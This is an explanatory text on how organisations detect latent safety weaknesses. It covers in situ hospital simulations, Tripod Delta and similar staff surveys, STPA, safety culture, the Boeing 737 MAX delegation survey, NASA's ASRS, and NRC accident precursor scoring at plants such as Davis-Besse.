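Observation can still miss a trap. ICAO advises airlines to observe around 50 randomly chosen crews in a large fleet. If a trap causes an error on 2% of flights, there is a 36% chance that the error won't occur on any of 50 observed flights, and only about a 26% chance that it will occur on two or more, the fewest that would suggest a pattern. Pilots may also behave better while someone is watching. Helmreich took the large number of deliberate violations as a sign that crews trusted the observers. The violations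 do suggest that crews weren't hiding everything, but they don't show how much was hidden.

To check the data, representatives of the airline and the pilots compare the observers' records with the airline's manuals and delete any "error" that breaks no written rule. For example, they would delete a note that a pilot failed to make a callout during the approach if no manual requires one. This prevents observers from imposing their own preferences, but it may also remove evidence of a trap when the trap is the lack of a rule.

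### Staging an emergency in the real workplace

Observers on 50 routine flights are very unlikely to see an engine fire, and observers on a ward could wait weeks before seeing a child's cardiac arrest. Hospitals can simulate such emergencies in situ, with the usual staff treating a manikin in their own workplace with their own equipment and then discussing what went wrong. The medical literature calls the weaknesses they find "latent safety threats". Many are latent pathogens or the error traps they produce, though some authors also include gaps in an individual's knowledge.

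Cincinnati Children's Hospital Medical Center ran 90 such simulations in its emergency department over a year. The organisers paged staff without warning, so people arrived expecting a real patient. Each simulation lasted up to ten minutes, with another ten for discussion, and 218 staff took part. Staff and organisers found 73 threats: 26 concerned equipment, 25 systems and resources, and 22 medication. Some equipment was missing or broken, some staff didn't know that kits for diluting critical drugs were available, and essential team members came late or not at all.

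In one scenario, a senior doctor deliberately gave electric shocks to the heart in a sequence that was not recommended. Several team members, including a senior trainee doctor, said afterwards that they had known it was wrong but had not intervened because he was in charge. Neither inspecting the equipment nor reading the written procedure would have revealed this trap.

The hospital's earlier training in a simulation laboratory had found only about one threat per seven simulations. A real department is a better place to look because it has its own cupboards, pagers and staff shortages. But the organisers also used a checklist to ask about threats after each simulation in the department, so some of the difference may come from people looking harder. Participants identified about a third of the threats, and nurses identified half of those. AHRQ notes that local staff sometimes know about a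 threat that nobody has formally reported. Its examples of what simulations can reveal include an oxygen supply without enough pressure for two patients at once.

The number of problems found per simulation varies. Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues, in *In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest*, found almost one system error per unannounced simulation, although they had not designed the study to look for them. The intensive care review *In Situ Simulation* cites 64 scheduled drills at a children's medical centre in Cincinnati that found 134 threats and knowledge gaps, about two per drill. It is hard to say whether the Cincinnati department was more dangerous or its observers counted more generously.

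Such comparisons look even less reliable in light of the largest recent review, *The use of healthcare simulation to identify and address latent safety threats* (Lounsbury, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025), which found that a third of its 66 studies did not state how they had identified the threats. *Using in Situ Simulation to Identify Latent Safety Threats in Emergency Medicine* (Grace and O'Malley, 2024) found that equipment was the most commonly reported kind of threat (83%), followed by teamwork and communication (67%). Equipment may be the biggest problem, but it may also be reported more often because a missing tube is easier to notice in ten minutes than a misunderstanding about who is in charge.

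Organisations do not always fix the threats they find. The Cincinnati department fixed all but two of the 73 threats it found. In the review by Lounsbury and colleagues, 80% of the 66 studies described some action, but only nine described accountability structures, such as assigning the work and following it up. In a survey of paediatric simulation programmes, 12 of 52 respondents said that a simulation had revealed a serious threat that nobody resolved and that later led to a safety event with a real patient. The Society for Simulation in Healthcare (2026) found no published standards for collecting, reporting or mitigating these threats, and its members' practices varied widely.

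Simulations also tend to avoid the worst conditions. The Cincinnati organisers cancelled 35 of the 125 they had planned (28%) because the department was too busy or had a critically ill patient. They had good reason to cancel, but defences are most likely to fail together during those hours, as in the earlier calculation with overloaded staff. As staff became used to the simulations, the organisers could run them with 70 patients in the department, when 35 or 40 would once have made them cancel.

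The choice of scenarios also limits what staff can find. A simulated cardiac arrest will not test how the department handles a poisoning. It may reveal that a drug kit is missing, which someone can replace that afternoon, but in ten minutes of discussion staff will rarely identify the purchasing or staffing decision that causes repeated shortages.

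## How are latent pathogens found across a whole organisation?

Finding the purchasing or staffing decision behind a recurring shortage requires evidence from the whole organisation, including departments that have had no trouble yet. Some methods collect it by asking staff about their working conditions, while others start from a model of who controls what.

### The eleven failure types

Tripod Delta is the best-known questionnaire method. Researchers at the universities of Leiden and Manchester, including Reason, developed it for Shell's oil and gas operations around 1990. Nobody could list every latent pathogen in an oil company, but the causes that investigators found in past accidents fell into a few categories, which the developers called general failure types. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Hazard Analysis* (2011) defines eleven. The last column of the table below applies them to the hypothetical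 hospital with two models of infusion pump.

| Failure type | What is poor | Possible sign in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Design of the plant or equipment | Two pump models use different units |
| Hardware | Condition or supply of equipment | Wards borrow pumps from each other |
| Procedures | Quality or availability of instructions | The pump guide covers only one model |
| Error-enforcing conditions | Working conditions that make mistakes likelier | Nurses set pumps in dim light |
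| Housekeeping | Tidiness and order | Both models sit unlabelled on one shelf |
| Training | Training or experience | Temporary nurses get no pump training |
| Incompatible goals | Protection of safety against time and budget pressure | Staff skip checks to free beds |
| Communication | Contact between staff or departments | Wards hear about new pumps on delivery day |
| Organisation | The way managers run the company and its projects | Nobody is responsible for alarm limits |
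| Maintenance management | Planning and quality of maintenance | Alarm tests are months overdue |
| Defences | Protection once something has gone wrong | The alarm limit is too high |

The categories are practical but somewhat untidy. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes maintenance management as a mixture of other types, but keeps it separate because maintenance plays a part in so many accidents. Defences differ from the other ten categories because they matter only after something has gone wrong.

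### From answers to a score

Tripod Delta uses indicators, which are answers to yes-or-no questions about recent events. These answers depend less on opinion than answers to a general question such as whether communication is good. For example, staff say whether they have gone to a meeting in the past four weeks that was not held. A missed meeting rarely endangers anyone, but many yes answers suggest that communication is breaking down.

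In his 1997 book, Reason described how experienced staff suggest indicators of each failure type in their own operation, so a drilling crew and a tanker crew get different questions. The developers store a few hundred questions in a database and draw 20 per failure type for each survey, or 220 in all, partly at random. They make sure that the questions cover each aspect of the failure type, such as missing and defective equipment, and that successive checklists are equally difficult. No two successive checklists share a question, so managers can't raise the next score just by fixing the items on the last list.

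Staff answer anonymously and explain their answers. Someone who has worked with an outdated procedure, for example, has to name it and say when they used it. These explanations make careless answers less likely and give managers something specific to fix.

Analysts score a failure type as the percentage of yes-or-no answers that match the desired ones, leaving out "don't know" and "not applicable". They then convert the score into a percentile, which shows how the organisation ranks against others in its industry. The ILO Encyclopaedia prints a sample list on communication, with answers from staff at more than 250 organisations in Western Europe. On that list, 8 desired answers out of 20 correspond to about the 22nd percentile and 10 out of 20 to about the 50th. Because two answers can move an organisation from the bottom quarter to the middle, it is important to average the answers of many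 people.

Without a "don't know" option, the list may miss weaknesses it is meant to detect. One sample question is whether the minutes of the last three safety meetings went to management, and an employee's not knowing may itself be a sign of such a weakness. The printed answer key also has some odd entries. It counts a suggestion box as a bad sign, perhaps because staff who can talk to their managers don't need one. It also counts being unable to hear each other in parts of the workplace as a good sign, which is probably a misprint.

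### Reading a profile

A profile is a bar chart of the scores for all eleven failure types. Suppose the hospital surveys its staff and gets these results for six of them. The numbers are invented.

| Failure type | Desired answers | Percentile among similar hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Housekeeping | 85% | 82 |
| Defences | 75% | 70 |
| Incompatible goals | 40% | 52 |
| Training | 60% | 48 |
| Procedures | 60% | 24 |
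| Design | 55% | 15 |

The percentiles point to design and procedures, where most similar hospitals do better. A manager who looked only at the middle column would start with incompatible goals. The manager then reads the explanations and finds that nurses on several wards have mentioned the pumps. The manager bases the purchase on these comments, because the low score for design could have had many causes.

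The score for defences is falsely reassuring. Staff know that the pumps have working alarms, so they give favourable answers, but they may not know about the flaw in the alarm limit. A questionnaire can't detect a hole in the defences that no respondent has noticed.

Percentiles can also hide a weakness that a whole industry shares. The hospital gave only 40% of the desired answers on incompatible goals, but it ranked near the middle because other hospitals are under the same pressure. If Rasmussen was right that cost pressure pushes organisations towards the safety boundary, an average rank on this failure type is weak evidence that the hospital is safe.

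The ILO Encyclopaedia advises managers to prioritise the failure types that score below average. It also warns them against taking money from the strong ones, since that spending probably keeps them strong. In Reason's account, managers work on the two or three worst failure types and survey again later. Van Beuzekom, Boer and colleagues (2012), in *Patient safety*, add that one person's improvement can become a latent risk for someone else. For example, if the hospital withdrew all its old pumps at once, it would remove the confusion over units but bring back the shortage. A repeat survey could catch this, although a better score is not yet evidence of fewer accidents.

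### Similar tools for railways, aircraft and operating theatres

British Rail developed its own tool, REVIEW, with Reason's help. Sarah Tozer and David Wharton-Street described it in a paper in the International Railway Safety Council's *Index of 1993 Conference Papers* (1993). A researcher first joined a track maintenance gang to see the work from the inside, and the team then interviewed staff of various grades. A sample of 33 problems raised by supervisors on the East Coast Main Line ranges from misted goggles and vandalism to different rules in different departments. A working group condensed the material into 16 factors, such as planning, contractors, and staffing and rostering.

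Tripod Delta's questions are about events, whereas REVIEW records how strongly people feel about each factor. Staff enter their ratings on a computer at least once every eight weeks and discuss the results at their regular safety briefings. The results depend heavily on how the analysts group people. In one part of the pilot, 317 ratings from freight staff in Yorkshire produced an average profile with no clear peaks, because staff in different grades and locations had different complaints. Strong opinions began to appear once the analysts looked only at the drivers.

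British Rail wanted at least 30% of each staff group at a location to take part. At a depot with ten drivers, three would be enough, so one annoyed driver could create a peak. Two months into a six-month pilot, the developers already expected the final results to prove REVIEW effective "conclusively", but their criteria covered matters such as ease of use and data handling. They did not plan to check whether the peaks corresponded to real weaknesses.

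*Pro-Active Safety Management* describes a trial of REVIEW at an Australian public rail authority. It concludes that the tool was useful for involving staff and deciding which areas needed attention. Its statistical analysis reduced the ratings to three underlying factors: policy and decision making, workplace culture, and operating conditions. A depot with four peaks may therefore have one problem that staff reported under four headings.

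MESH (Managing Engineering Safety Health) was British Airways' version for aircraft maintenance. According to Reason's 1997 book, a random sample of hangar staff rated local conditions such as fatigue, tools and paperwork, while managers rated organisational factors such as planning and commercial pressure. This split makes sense because mechanics know whether they had the right spanner and managers know how they drew up the schedule, but it also means that managers rate their own work.

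The Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Health of Aviation Maintenance Engineering* (2003) describes a later British tool for the same industry. The consultants who designed it rejected accident and incident counts as a measure of a company's safety because such events are rare, luck affects them, and a rise may only mean that staff are reporting more. Instead, staff said whether they agreed with general statements and which conditions had led them or a colleague into a mistake or confusion. A separate questionnaire covered the parts of the job that caused the most difficulty. The benchmark for comparing firms came from only four companies, so a firm could learn little from it about the industry as a whole.

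Van Beuzekom and colleagues developed the Leiden Operating Theatre and Intensive Care Scale (LOTICS) for hospitals. It covers ten latent risk factors adapted from Tripod Delta's failure types. They merged design, hardware and maintenance into one factor and added staffing, teamwork and situational awareness (knowing what is happening in the operation and what is likely to happen next). They admit that situational awareness may result from the other factors, but they kept it because it appeared reliably as a distinct factor in their data.

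Averages can hide disagreements in hospitals too. Van Beuzekom and colleagues cite studies in which doctors rated teamwork in the operating theatre as good and nurses rated it as poor. Averaging the two would give a moderately good rating that matched neither group's view. The disagreement is probably more useful to know about, since a surgeon who thinks everyone feels free to speak is unlikely to ask whether anyone is holding back.

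### Working from a model of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that can find a weakness before staff notice it. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. In Leveson's view, an accident can happen even when every part works as designed, if the people and machines that control a process let it leave its safe limits. The hospital's pumps are an example, since both models and their alarms work as their makers intended.

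The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. In the hospital, the loss is a patient's death and the dangerous condition is a drug flowing at the wrong rate. The analysts then draw a diagram of who controls what. An equipment committee approves pumps, engineers set the alarm limits, nurses set the rates, and the pumps control the drug's flow. The diagram also shows the feedback each controller receives, such as the number on a pump's display.

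The analysts consider four ways each control action could be unsafe. The table lists them for one action by a nurse and one by the committee.

| How the action could be unsafe | A nurse sets the rate | The committee approves a pump |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The nurse leaves the rate unchanged after the doctor lowers the dose | The committee approves nothing during a shortage |
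| Someone takes it when it creates a danger | The nurse enters milligrams on a pump set in millilitres | The committee approves a pump with different units |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse starts the infusion before the colleague's check | The committee approves the pump before engineers review the alarm limits |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The nurse lets the infusion run after the patient should have stopped | A temporary approval continues after the shortage ends |

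Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. The nurse may believe that the pump takes milligrams, and she won't learn otherwise from a display that shows "5" without a unit. The committee may believe that its pumps are interchangeable, because nobody on the wards tells it how staff enter the rates. In this way, the analysts trace a possible keypad error back to a committee that may never have seen the ward. They could do the whole analysis before the first new pump arrived.

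The work grows quickly with the number of control actions. Two gave eight possibilities, so a hospital with 50 would have 200, and each could arise in several different circumstances. STPA does not assign probabilities, so the analysts have to judge which possibilities matter most. The diagram can also be wrong, for example if it shows a colleague checking every setting when that colleague is often called away at night. The analysts have then modelled the written procedure instead of work as done, and they need candid staff to correct the diagram.

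### Watching the assumptions

A hospital that has made its pumps safe can still become unsafe when something changes. In 2015, Leveson argued that companies should monitor the specific assumptions on which their safety depends, so that they notice such changes in time. Companies often instead use general figures, such as minor injuries or overdue maintenance, as leading indicators, meaning measures that should give warning before an accident.

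The hospital's alarm limit of 20 depends on the assumption that every pump uses the same unit. Under Leveson's proposal, the hospital would write this assumption down, name a person responsible for it, and decide how to check it. The hospital could help keep the assumption true by buying only pumps set in millilitres. It could also prepare for the assumption to fail, for instance by fitting displays that show the dose in both units, and decide in advance to hold a review whenever it changes supplier. Leveson took these ideas from a method for planning under uncertainty developed at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute.

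Writing an assumption down doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. NASA's 1980 entry on Challenger's booster joint recorded both the assumption that the joint had a backup and the reason to doubt it, and the shuttle flew anyway. People also rarely write down what seems obvious. Before the second model arrived, few people at the hospital would have thought to record that all the pumps used the same unit.

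### Safety culture and bad news

People also have to pass warnings on and listen to them. Safety culture is the shared beliefs and habits that shape how an organisation treats hazards, mistakes and bad news. The American sociologist Ron Westrum distinguished three kinds of organisation by how they handle information. In a pathological organisation, people hide information and punish whoever brings it. In a bureaucratic one, information goes through official channels and may get stuck there. In a generative one, people look for information and welcome whoever brings it.

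Patrick Hudson, a Leiden psychologist who also worked on Tripod Delta, expanded this into a five-step scale. The right-hand column shows how the hospital might respond to the pump near miss at each step.

| Step | Likely response to the near miss |
|---|---|
| Pathological | Managers discipline the nurse, and colleagues learn to keep quiet |
| Reactive | Managers do little until a patient is harmed |
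| Calculative | Safety staff record the event and add it to the monthly figures |
| Proactive | Managers look for other equipment with mixed units |
| Generative | Staff at all levels raise such problems unprompted, and managers expect them to |

A large organisation can be on several steps of the scale at once. Van Beuzekom and colleagues, who include Hudson, note that people can think they are close to the most advanced level when they are nowhere near it. The Civil Aviation Authority pointed out that a good culture mainly reduces deliberate violations and does much less about slips and honest mistakes. Nurses in a generative hospital could still key 5 into the wrong pump, although the hospital would probably hear about it sooner.

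Many companies measure culture with a survey that asks staff whether they agree with statements about their managers and colleagues. The hardest thing to measure is whether the company means what it says. The Civil Aviation Authority found that maintenance companies often train engineers to follow procedures, then unofficially encourage them to break those procedures to get the job done. It suggested that a key question would have been whether the company would support or penalise an engineer who refused to sign off work done incorrectly. Its questionnaire omitted that question but included other statements about the double standard.

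A poor survey result does not show how to improve the safety culture. Reason wrote that a safety culture emerges gradually from persistent, practical measures rather than from the shock of a near-disaster. For the hospital, this would mean fixing the pumps that staff complained about and telling staff that they have been fixed. This is likely to improve the next survey result more than a campaign about speaking up.

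### The Boeing survey of 2016

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to review every new Boeing design in full, so a unit of Boeing employees does much of the work on its behalf. These employees are a defence against unsafe designs, but their pay comes from the company whose designs they approve. In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its employees about this conflict. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it, according to a letter to colleagues from DeFazio and Larsen, the chairs of the House Transportation Committee and its aviation subcommittee.

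The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, about four months after the survey, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Two MAX aircraft later crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. The Claims Journal's *Lawmakers Probing Boeing 737 Max Seek Safety Agency’s Employee Survey Records* (2020) reports that the crashes killed 346 people, and that the committee investigated and partly blamed problems with the system of delegated approvals. Boeing therefore had evidence of a weakness in this defence almost two years before the first crash.

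Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* notes that the survey covered staff working on a range of airliners. It could not have shown anyone which system on the MAX was dangerous, but it was a reason to re-examine what the unit had approved under pressure, and there was still time to do that before certification.

Congress later received the survey results from an individual rather than in the documents Boeing formally handed over. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that two senior Boeing officials dismissed the concerns in interviews with the committee's staff. A manager who wanted reassurance could have found it in the same survey, where more than 80% of respondents were confident that procedures existed for dealing with excessive pressure. But 29% feared what would happen if they reported pressure, so a reporting procedure was of little use to them.

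The problem was still present in 2021, when 35% of the Boeing employees interviewed in an FAA survey raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Aviacionaldia's *FAA Probing Whether Boeing Employees Being Pressured* (2021). Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* covered a survey that Boeing itself commissioned, in which 24.1% of respondents expressed some concern and the number of concerns appeared to be falling. The questions and methods differed, so 39%, 35% and 24.1% do not establish a steady improvement. Pressure also extended beyond the approval unit. Gulf News reported on a survey of about 2,100 Boeing workers in May 2024, four months after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Fewer than half of the frontline manufacturing staff said that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards.

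### What each method needs

The choice between these methods depends largely on what an organisation already has.

| Method | What it needs | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tripod Delta | Candid staff and a benchmark from similar organisations | Weaknesses that the whole industry shares |
| REVIEW and MESH | Candid staff who keep taking part | Conditions that staff have come to regard as normal |
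| STPA | An accurate model of the system | Connections that the analysts leave out |
| Assumption monitoring | A written list of assumptions and someone to check them | Assumptions too obvious to write down |
| Culture survey | Staff who trust that their answers are anonymous | Technical faults that nobody connects with culture |

A missing benchmark is the easiest of these problems to work around. An organisation with no real peers can compare its departments with each other, or with their own earlier scores, as REVIEW's users did with grades and locations. It loses only the ability to tell whether its best department performs well.

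A lack of candour is more serious, because frightened staff may give reassuring answers that make the profile look healthy. Managers can reduce the fear by having an outside body collect the answers, as airlines did when cockpit observers sent their forms to Texas. They can also start with STPA, since analysts can build a first model from design documents and organisation charts without asking anyone to criticise a manager. Analysts will still need to ask the night nurse whether the second check takes place.

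## What can near misses reveal, and how are they ranked?

A near miss is stronger evidence of a weakness than a survey answer, because a hazard actually got past at least one defence. The near miss on the hypothetical ward revealed the confusion over units, the silent alarm and how much the ward relied on a colleague's check. The hospital can learn from it only if somebody reports the near miss, and the nurse who keyed in the wrong number has good reasons not to report it.

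### Getting people to report

Pilots have similar reasons. The FAA can fine them or suspend their licences, so a pilot who reports a mistake to it may be supplying the evidence. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the US aircraft owners' and pilots' association (AOPA), quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting a reporting programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over anyone's licence, to run one, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976.

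Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others send NASA an account of anything they think worth reporting. NASA's analysts keep the reporter's identity confidential, study the account and pass on warnings about the hazards they find. They also publish lessons in a bulletin, *CALLBACK*. This feedback shows people that somebody read what they sent, which gives them a reason to report again.

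People who report also get limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days and meets other conditions. For example, the violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime or an accident. Pilots therefore have much less reason to report deliberate shortcuts, which were common in Helmreich's cockpit audits.

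Any such rule has to separate acts that deserve punishment from acts that don't. Reason used the term "just culture" for an organisation whose members agree on where that line falls, and he thought that people would not trust a reporting system without one. In his 1997 book, he described a substitution test, which judges an act by whether another person with the same training might have done the same thing in the same circumstances. The nurse passes easily, because senior nurses and newcomers both key in the wrong number, but a nurse who came to work drunk would fail.

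Bad habits that everyone shares are harder to deal with. If the whole ward skips the second check on busy nights, a nurse who skips it also passes the test. Punishing only her would be unfair and would probably stop others from admitting the habit. But even if she is blameless, the hospital still has to restore or replace the check.

### Why the number of reports is misleading

NASA generally receives more than 10,000 aviation safety reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all. These totals show that people use the reporting system, but they don't measure how dangerous flying is. Suppose a hospital has 100 near misses in a year and staff report 10 of them. Managers then promise not to discipline anyone who reports, and they fix some of the equipment. The next year, staff report 40 of 80 near misses. Reports have quadrupled although the hospital has become safer.

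A fall in reports is just as ambiguous, because nobody can tell from the totals alone what caused it. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a reporting programme for US charter operators and similar companies. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows monthly reports falling from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggested seasonal effects, better training and improved safety as explanations, but acknowledged that fewer people might be taking part. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, it called the decline over the year encouraging, but promised to watch for "Reporting Fatigue". The year's total of 2,079 reports implies an average of about 168 a month in the second half, so the fall to 146 did not continue.

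To tell whether the number of reports reflects safety or people's willingness to report, an organisation needs a second source that doesn't depend on that willingness, such as flight recorders or a pump's own log of settings. Even without one, a single honest report can establish that something is possible and how it happened. But more than 10,000 reports arrive each month, so someone has to decide which matter most.

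### Scoring events at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ranks events by how close they came to damaging a reactor's core. It looks for accident precursors, which are events or discovered faults that are part of a sequence leading to a serious accident. An independent committee recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, and the NRC set up the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The law requires US nuclear plants to report certain events, so the programme depends less on goodwill than NASA's does.

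The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the process:

1. Engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory screen the plants' reports for events such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. They drop about 85% of the reports.
2. An analyst reviews the rest. A quick calculation with pessimistic assumptions is often enough to show that an event is not a precursor.
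3. For the remaining events, the analyst adjusts the NRC's risk model of that particular plant. Equipment that failed is now certain to fail, while equipment that worked keeps its usual chance of failing.
4. The analyst calculates the probability of core damage, taking account of what the crew could have done to recover. A second analyst checks the work, and if the event is a precursor the plant has 30 days to comment.

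An event is a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. For an event that actually disturbs the reactor, such as an emergency shutdown, the threshold for a precursor is one in a million or the plant's own score for a standard disturbance, whichever is greater. The standard disturbance is an unrecoverable loss of the normal means of removing heat.

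This exception mattered at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024, when a transformer caught fire and the reactor shut down automatically. The event scored 6 in a million, but Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million, so it did not count as a precursor. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, lists 165 event reports for that year. Analysts examined 24 events in more detail, and the final count was ten precursors, including one from an inspection finding rather than an event report.

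### A small event tree

An event tree sets out what could happen after a disturbance, one defence at a time. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid. It has two diesel generators, A and B, and either can run the cooling pumps alone. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the core for as long as necessary. If that fails too, the crew can still prevent damage by restoring power quickly. In this invented example, each generator normally fails 5% of the time, the steam pump 10%, and the attempt to restore power 20%.

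Generator A fails to start and B works. The analyst sets A's chance of failure to 100% and leaves the other numbers unchanged.

| What happens after A fails | Calculation | Probability | Core damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B starts | 95% | 95% | No |
| B fails, steam pump works | 5% × 90% | 4.5% | No |
| B and pump fail, crew restores power | 5% × 10% × 80% | 0.4% | No |
| B and pump fail, power stays off | 5% × 10% × 20% | 0.1% | Yes |

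The score is 0.1%, or one in a thousand, which is just high enough to count as a significant precursor. If A had only its usual 5% chance of failing, the score would have been one in 20,000. B starting doesn't lower the score, because the score is meant to measure how much the plant was relying on B.

The result also assumes that A's failure doesn't change B's chance of failing. If A failed because of a badly made part and B contains the same part, B might fail 25% of the time instead of 5%, and the score would rise to one in 200. The NRC tries to allow for shared causes of this kind in its models.

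When a test reveals a fault before any disturbance occurs, the analyst calculates how much the fault increased the probability of core damage while it was present. Suppose A was unable to work for three months and the grid fails about once in 25 years. The chance of losing power during those months was 1%, and the chance that core damage would follow was 0.1%, so the overall chance of core damage was 10 in a million. The usual risk over three months is 0.5 in a million, so the fault added 9.5 in a million.

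Such faults are common among real precursors. Four of the ten that Hunter lists for 2024 involved a diesel generator unavailable for 93 to 96 days. In three of them, the NRC had already used its inspection process to put the added risk between one in a million and one in 100,000, the same range as the invented example.

Analysts also check whether faults overlapped. If B had been out for five days of maintenance during the three months when A was faulty, a loss of power in those five days would have had a 2% chance of causing core damage. Those five days would have added about 11 in a million to the overall chance of core damage, more than the rest of the three months combined. NRC analysts look for overlaps in the plant's other event reports, going back no more than a year. They can miss some, because plants don't usually have to report the failure of one piece of equipment when a duplicate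 is available. Inspection reports and conversations with inspectors reveal some of the overlaps that event reports miss.

A hospital has no comparable risk model, but it can use the same reasoning. Once the nurse had keyed 5 into the old pump, the alarm was certain not to sound, and only the colleague's check could stop the error. If the colleague is away from the ward 10% of the time, about one such error in ten will reach a patient. That makes this near miss more urgent than one where three good defences were still in place, even if staff report the second kind far more often.

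### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio reduced the supply of water to one of its steam generators. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened and closed repeatedly, then stuck open. Cooling water escaped, but the instruments indicated that the system had plenty, and the operators cut back the emergency supply. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the core was undamaged.

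Babcock & Wilcox had supplied that reactor and the one at Three Mile Island. One of its engineers saw that the operators' mistake could be disastrous at higher power, and in February 1978 he urged the company to give operators clear instructions not to cut the emergency supply too soon. The company had sent no new instructions by 28 March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made the same mistake, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and much of the core melted.

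The misleading instruments were an error trap, since they led two crews at different plants to make the same error. Somebody had recognised the trap more than a year before the accident, but the warning never left the supplier. In *Three Mile Island*, the GAO, Congress's audit agency, reviewed eight investigations and found that the regulator, the NRC, had known about many of the deficiencies behind the accident for some time but had not considered most of them important.

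A precursor programme might not have prevented this. The NRC later gave the 1977 event a score of one in a thousand, which would have put it near the bottom of the list of significant precursors. Less than three months after that event, staff at Davis-Besse found both emergency feedwater pumps out of order, which scored 30 times higher. The score measures how close one plant came to core damage on one occasion, not how many other crews could fall into the same trap, which was the more important question in 1978.

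### The corroded reactor head in 2002

In early 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, workers at Davis-Besse found cracks in several nozzles that pass through the lid, or head, of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the cracks and eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the head. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the pressure. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor.

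The NRC scored the discovery at 6 in a thousand. The analysis covered the corroded head together with two other problems found on different dates. Debris could have clogged the sump that collects escaped water for reuse, and the high-pressure pumps might have failed while recirculating that water. If the head had burst, the plant would have depended on both the sump and the pumps, so scoring the three faults separately would have left out much of the danger.

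The corrosion had been developing for years, and there were signs of it. Rust and boric acid repeatedly clogged air filters in the building around the reactor, and staff kept changing the filters. The precursor programme could not score the weakness until somebody looked under the deposits on the reactor head and found it.

### What the scores leave out

The scores also depend on what the risk models contain. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all its models in December 2017 and high winds in 2020. Most of the models still leave out fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks from other documents. Yet one of the programme's highest scores, 4 in 10, was for a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. It started when an engineer used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to the cables of the safety systems.

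Organisational causes are harder to add to an event tree than fires. The tree has branches for generators, pumps and the crew's actions, but none for a maintenance budget. Suppose budget cuts caused generator A's failure in the earlier example, and also doubled the chances of failure for B and the steam pump each. The true score would be four in a thousand instead of one. An analyst who marks A as repaired in the model but leaves the other numbers unchanged will wrongly conclude that the plant's risk is back to normal.

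The yearly totals need careful reading for the same reason as NASA's. Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, but two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. The report treats the lack of a statistically significant rise as a sign that the plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. That is weak evidence when two events can make up most of a decade's risk. The latest three years also included 16 precursors involving diesel generators, equalling the programme's record.

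Inspectors supply some of the information that the calculation leaves out. Hunter reports that where their findings had a large effect on an event's risk, the most likely causes were inadequate procedures and ineffective programmes for correcting known problems. Both are latent pathogens that could affect many pieces of equipment at once.

Grouping precursors by plant can also point to possible organisational causes. Davis-Besse appears seven times on the NRC's list of significant precursors between 1977 and 2002, with causes that include a maintenance error, an operator's error, blown fuses and corrosion. These events might share an organisational cause. They might also reflect bad luck or the problems of a new plant, since three of them occurred within a few months in 1977. The list is a good reason to examine how Davis-Besse was managed, but the scores alone aren't enough to show which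 explanation is right.

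## Can a latent pathogen be recognised before the accident?

Several critics of Reason's work doubt that warning signs are nearly as clear beforehand as they seem in hindsight. At Davis-Besse, staff changed clogged air filters for years before anyone found the hole in the reactor head. The filters look like an obvious warning once people know about the hole.

Doubt about whether latent pathogens can be recognised in advance applies to two claims. One is that people can predict a particular accident, such as a patient being given an overdose on a certain ward this year. The other is that they can identify a condition worth fixing on present evidence, such as two pump models that make a fivefold overdose an easy mistake. The pumps may be worth fixing even if they would never have harmed a patient.

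Reason's position lay between the two. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, he argued in 1988 that accidents become more likely as pathogens accumulate. He also thought that a few indicators could reveal how safe an organisation is, much as a doctor uses heart rate and blood pressure to assess a patient. He was describing general risk rather than forecasting any one accident.

### Hindsight

Investigators know how the accident ended, which may change what they notice. *Hindsight bias* describes one of the classic experiments on this problem, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran in 1975. Five groups of students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. The researchers told each of four groups that a different outcome had occurred, such as a British victory or a stalemate. All the students then said how probable they would have thought each outcome.

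People tend to rate an outcome as more probable once they have been told it happened. This is hard to defend as good reasoning, because the four groups in the experiment were told different outcomes, at most one of which was true. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the 1975 article, reported that knowing the outcome also changed which facts people considered relevant, and that they were largely unaware of this. In two further experiments, people overestimated how much they would have known without being told the outcome, and how much others had known.

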